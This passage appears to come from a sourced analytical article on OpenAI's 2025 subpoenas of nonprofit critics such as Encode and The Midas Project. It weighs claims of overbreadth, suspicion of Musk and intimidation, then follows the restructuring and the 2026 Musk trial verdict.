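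### Were the requests too broad?

Much of the October argument confused how broad OpenAI's requests were with whether its suspicions about Musk were sincere and why it sent the subpoenas. Kwon defended the breadth of the requests by saying that "all documents" was standard language, which lawyers then negotiate down. He wrote that critics who fixed on one word were ignoring hundreds of others that showed the real concern was Musk. He also pointed out that Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53. This is a fair point in OpenAI's favour, because The Midas Project was a registered supporter of the bill, and a company trying to map the bill's supporters would have had reason to ask Johnston about it too.

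But nothing in the hundreds of other words limited the SB 53 request to Musk. Howard, whom thezvi describes as no friend of AI safety advocates, read the list that Kwon had published and concluded that it did not support Kwon's claims. The defence also depends on negotiation following the requests, and Calvin and Kwon disagreed about how much had taken place in Encode's case.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, objected that some of the messages OpenAI had demanded involved its own former employees, a particular problem because SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Lawyers might have agreed to exclude such messages, but the request as served included them.

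James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that Kwon's approach might be appropriate in litigation between companies as large as X and OpenAI. He called it "really oppressive" when used against nonprofits, because even a recipient with nothing to hide must pay for searches and lawyers. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover those fees. He also found it hard to see how Musk's funding of critics would be relevant to the lawsuit.

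Commentators disagreed more about how extreme the subpoenas were than about whether they asked for too much. The journalist Timothy Lee called them "scorched-earth legal tactics" and said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. Former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo thought the phrase was extremely hyperbolic. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, said OpenAI seemed to have overreached, but thanked it for using the courts, where people could criticise what it did. Kwon never argued that OpenAI needed every document it had requested, and his point about negotiation implies that its lawyers expected to accept fewer.

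### Did OpenAI really suspect Musk?

There is reasonable evidence that OpenAI did suspect its competitors of backing its critics. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* describes a call on which an OpenAI representative suggested to nonprofits opposed to the restructuring that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to "reveal themselves". Catherine Bracy, who had dealt with the company, told the *Standard* that it seemed very paranoid about Musk and that this was driving its strategy. Even Calvin said in September that OpenAI's leaders were in a "paranoid bubble". He said they saw their enemies everywhere because Meta was trying to poach their staff and Musk seemed "genuinely out to get them".

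The suspicion had some basis in Musk's talks with Zuckerberg and his past gifts to the Future of Life Institute. But OpenAI also relied on much weaker clues. It subpoenaed Jeffrey Gardner of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, a group that had helped write a bill to block the restructuring. Gardner taught law school admission test preparation and lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI called him a "prop" used to hide an opponent's true identity. The elderly couple who owned the house said that the street had once been called Tesla Street and that Musk knew nothing about it (quoted in The Decoder).

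The nonprofits' public record suggested that Musk was not backing them. Encode had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about nonconsensual nude images produced by xAI, Musk's AI company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had criticised xAI for abandoning its status as a public benefit corporation. Samuel Hammond, a commentator on AI policy, found the idea of Musk funding the nonprofits amusing because his foundation was notorious for giving away so little.

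None of this rules out funding from some other competitor, and Kwon wrote in October that OpenAI was still curious whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. thezvi rejected that theory in the case of Moskovitz, arguing that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic because he cared about AI safety and that the regulation he funded would mostly hurt Anthropic's business. Outsiders can't easily check that claim about his motives. Anthropic openly supported SB 53, but its agreement with Encode about the bill is not evidence that it funded Encode.

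Some critics doubted that OpenAI believed its own theory. In September thezvi thought the theory was more likely rhetoric, noting that Lehane had coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" in the 1990s to dismiss allegations against Bill Clinton. But thezvi acknowledged that people under enough pressure can come to believe such things.

Calvin's emphasis changed from a sincere but mistaken belief in September to a pretext in October. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's lawyers may have honestly suspected Musk and still used the opportunity to ask about matters unrelated to him. An honest suspicion would explain the questions about Musk's donations, but not a demand for Encode's emails with legislators who had never dealt with him.

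### Was intimidation the aim?

Helen Toner, who resigned from OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, was among those who saw the subpoenas as intimidation. She praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, also considered the subpoenas an attempt to intimidate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that almost nobody working at the company would have known about them. If he was right, only a few executives or lawyers could have intended them to intimidate.

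On 10 October Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He was speaking for himself and took no position on SB 53. He compared the subpoenas to what he regarded as the company's worst crisis so far. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had exposed agreements that barred departing staff from criticising OpenAI, backed by threats to their equity. OpenAI retreated once the agreements became public. Achiam concluded that the company would lose people's trust if it even seemed to "put the little guy in our crosshairs".

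Johnston made the same comparison more harshly, writing that OpenAI had once tried to silence its employees and was now doing the same to charities. Achiam thought the 2024 episode also showed that the company could admit a mistake and correct it. He did not accuse anyone of planning to frighten Encode, but wrote that power is misused through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges.

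Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired outside lawyers who "use scorched-earth tactics all the time" and failed to supervise them closely. He wasn't sure this was any better, but it would mean nobody at OpenAI had set out to harass supporters of the bill. thezvi found the explanation plausible and said an apology along those lines would have done much to repair the damage. Kwon instead defended the subpoenas as "a routine step in litigation". His posts made the company responsible for the tactics after the fact, but they don't show who chose the subpoenas' wording in August or why.

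Ray Seilie, a litigator, pointed out that OpenAI had not demanded depositions, in which Calvin and Johnston would have had to answer its lawyers' questions under oath. This is evidence that OpenAI was not trying to inflict as much pain as possible on its critics, but it could still have been trying to make criticism expensive.

Page thought OpenAI was either on a fishing expedition or deliberately intimidating its critics. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation favoured the first explanation, telling Field that OpenAI was trying to find out what her organisation was planning on the restructuring. Either way, Page said, the result was "an effective tax on criticism", because lawyers are expensive. OpenAI's aim is harder to establish than that effect. The timing and breadth of the requests make intimidation a reasonable suspicion, but none of the critics produced an internal message or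 instruction showing that OpenAI intended it.

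## October 2025 to December 2026: costs, the restructuring and the Musk trial

### Legal fees and insurance

Encode's lawyers worked for free. Calvin told Field that this had saved the group thousands of dollars, or perhaps tens of thousands. A bill near the top of that range would have taken a large share of The Midas Project's income, which was less than $75,000 the year before.

Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, said a motion to quash the subpoenas would cost a nonprofit as much in legal fees as responding to them. He also likened the subpoenas to Musk's ruinous litigation against nonprofits that had criticised X. The comparison was uncomfortable for OpenAI, which was accusing Musk of using the courts to harass it.

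Johnston said that after the subpoenas arrived, he tried to buy legal insurance and every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore also mentions the refusals in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Neither Field nor Landymore names an insurer or quotes a refusal, so the claim rests on Johnston's word.

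The claim is believable, since an insurer would naturally ask a new customer about existing legal disputes. But Johnston applied only after OpenAI had subpoenaed him, and insurers might have been wary of a tiny group that campaigned against large companies even without the subpoena. Landymore attributes the refusals to news coverage of the dispute, which Johnston's own posts had helped generate. Johnston was tentative about whether OpenAI had wanted this result. He said that making a group uninsurable was one way to constrain its speech, and that "maybe that's what's happened to us".

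Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation was mainly concerned that the subpoenas drew attention away from OpenAI's restructuring, which she told Field was the real story. She called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique". Her foundation wanted California's attorney general to put OpenAI's charitable assets under independent governance, but in October 2025 reporters were asking about the subpoenas instead.

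### After discovery closed

OpenAI was still serving subpoenas at the start of October. Kwon announced that month that discovery had closed, with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered, so the company was unlikely to get the documents in time for the trial. No recipient appears to have said publicly that it gave OpenAI a full donor list or its correspondence about SB 53. OpenAI does not appear to have apologised for the subpoenas or formally withdrawn them.

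OpenAI did not respond to questions for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), which discussed the subpoenas at some length. In the article, Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, called the subpoenas "distressing" and a sign of how competitive the AI industry had become. Ross was unlikely to be biased against OpenAI, which had chosen him in 2025 for a temporary commission that advised it on its charitable work.

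In a 2026 interview with the media organisation More Perfect Union, Johnston again complained about the breadth of the demands and said it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address. Landymore's headline, which refers to "threats and demands", goes further than the known facts. A process server knocked on Johnston's door while he was away, and nothing else happened at the house.

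Johnston also discussed the subpoenas and his response on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. The institute had been subpoenaed too, so neither side of the conversation is likely to be neutral. OpenAI plainly hadn't silenced Johnston, but it is much harder to tell whether the subpoenas deterred former employees from confiding in him, because there is no record of sources who decided not to contact him.

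### The restructuring goes ahead

OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, about two weeks after Calvin and Johnston went public. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal authority over the corporation and received a 26 percent stake in it. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that stake accounted for most of the foundation's roughly $130 billion in assets, which made the foundation the largest nonprofit in the United States.

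California's attorney general let the plan proceed by signing a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, while Delaware's issued a letter stating that it did not object (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that both attached oversight conditions and acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. OpenAI had cited discussions with the two offices when it decided to keep the nonprofit in control (QOSHE, *OpenAI presses for investigation of Musk 'anti-competitive behavior' ahead of trial*).

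This formally met Encode's central demand that a charity stay in charge, but the foundation shared all but one of its board members with the company. Bell said the two were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She contrasted the arrangement with California's health insurance conversions in the 1990s, when nonprofit insurers could become for-profit only after transferring their charitable assets to separately governed foundations.

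Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, saw the close connection as an advantage. He wrote that the more the company succeeded, the more the nonprofit's stake would be worth and the more the nonprofit could spend on charity. This answers concerns about the foundation's budget. But Encode had asked in its brief whether anyone with a legal duty to put safety first could still stop the company, and a board made up of nearly the same people is a weak check.

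The foundation's early grants included money for one of OpenAI's critics. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits, which one foundation president called "an embarrassingly small amount" given its resources. One recipient was PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition formed to contest the restructuring. PICO received $450,000 with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed another member of the coalition, the San Francisco Foundation.

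PICO said it would keep pressing the foundation to give more. On 6 May 2026, during the Musk trial, the coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI on the restructuring. It argued that testimony was exposing new evidence of "potential governance failures" (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

### Kwon's letter to the attorneys general

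OpenAI had complained to the same officials about Musk a month earlier. On 6 April, three weeks before jury selection, Kwon wrote to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, urging them to consider investigating "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates (Varghese (2026), *OpenAI urges California, Delaware to investigate Musk's 'anti-competitive behavior'*). He wrote that Musk had "repeatedly attempted – and failed – to wrest control of the nonprofit" for personal gain (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)).

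Kwon's main concern was the agreements that had allowed the restructuring. He said Musk's claim for more than $100 billion would cripple the foundation and enrich Musk with money meant for the public. That same month, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, which greatly weakened the argument that the claim would enrich him.

Kwon also warned that Musk would use the trial to attack OpenAI's discussions with the two offices. But Judge Gonzalez Rogers had dealt with most of that problem on 25 March, at Musk's request. Her pretrial order excluded California's memorandum and Delaware's letter. It allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that negotiations had taken place, but not what the officials had decided. She said she would not allow "a mini-trial" on the subject.

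The letter cited an article in The New Yorker as evidence of a wider campaign. The magazine had reported that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, were circulating dozens of pages of research on Altman's companies, associates and private life. One intermediary claimed that someone was tracking Altman's flights. Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’* quotes the passage and says the letter also accused Meta of taking part in coordinated attacks.

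If The New Yorker's account is right, OpenAI had grounds to believe that Musk worked against it through other people. The account is better evidence than anything Kwon offered in October. But the passage describes opposition research on Altman and does not connect Musk to any nonprofit's campaign against the restructuring or for SB 53.

The passages that the press quoted from Kwon's letter don't mention Encode, The Midas Project or any other nonprofit critic. This suggests that OpenAI had not found a charity secretly working for Musk, because officials who supervise charities were the obvious people to inform if it had.

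### The trial and its verdict

On 24 April, before the case reached a jury, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims, which left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint (Fortune (2026)). These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI and its leaders had profited at the charity's expense in a way the law should undo.

The jury heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for about two hours. On 18 May it found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). Musk had said that he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was turning into a for-profit venture, which would have put his 2024 lawsuit within the limit. The jurors must have decided that he knew, or should have known, well before then. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB's *Jury sides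 with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

The verdict was a clear win for OpenAI, but it did not decide whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. The nonprofits that opposed the restructuring could still argue that it had, and Eyes on OpenAI's request to Bonta did not depend on when Musk sued.

The jury also made no finding about Musk's own behaviour. OpenAI had argued that he had "unclean hands", a defence under which a person's misconduct can bar him from certain remedies. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that defence concerned his efforts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business, so the jurors would not have been considering the funding of critics even if they had reached it.

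Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, saying the result would create "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). By 26 May his lawyers were preparing that appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026). No decision on an appeal appears to have followed by December 2026.

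OpenAI's counterclaims matter more for the subpoenas because they were the legal reason for asking about Musk's allies. The May verdict did not decide them, and it is unclear what happened to them afterward. OpenAI had told outsiders that it needed their files to prove a campaign by Musk, but the trial ended without a finding on whether that campaign existed.

### Evidence of links between Musk and the nonprofits

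OpenAI was suspicious of its nonprofit opponents before it issued the subpoenas. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) reports that OpenAI's lawyer suggested in a spring 2025 letter that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity was echoing arguments Musk had made in court. The coalition denied any link to Musk, and shared arguments are poor evidence of one.

The clearest new evidence concerned Meta. Messages revealed in March 2026 show Musk asking Zuckerberg whether he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others". Zuckerberg suggested discussing it by phone, Gizmodo reports, but did not join the bid. The exchange supported OpenAI's questions about Meta, but not its questions about who funded Encode.

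Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who endorsed Encode's brief in 2024, became Musk's expert witness on AI safety. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in March that he could testify about the technology's power, its risks and the incentives to pursue it, but she excluded his opinion that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic. Russell's role was public, and he had studied AI for nearly 50 years. Musk and Encode drew on the same expert, but that does not show that Musk directed or paid for Encode's work.

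Replying to Kwon in October 2025, Johnston wrote that The Midas Project had "never spoken with or taken funding from Musk and ilk" and would have said so if OpenAI had asked. He added that the group had said Musk managed xAI so badly that he made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

The pretrial order shows how much OpenAI could learn about Musk without the nonprofits' help. Gonzalez Rogers called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" to his credibility and financial motives. She declined to exclude the deposition testimony and exhibits on that subject that he had challenged, and allowed some questions about whether he had used political power to harm competitors. OpenAI's lawyer then cross-examined him before the jury. The trial appears to have produced no evidence that Musk funded or coordinated with any of the subpoenaed groups, apart from his donations to the Future of Life Institute,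 which had long been public.

After the verdict, OpenAI published a web page setting out its case against Musk. On it, OpenAI accuses him of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and of working with Zuckerberg, but does not mention the subpoenas or any nonprofit critic. If OpenAI had evidence linking Musk to these critics, it had a strong incentive to publicise it. A hidden donation is still possible, particularly as Encode had refused to hand over its private communications. The trial also did not test O'Leary's broader suspicion, because Moskovitz and Omidyar, the investors in Anthropic whose funding interested OpenAI, were not parties to Musk's lawsuit.
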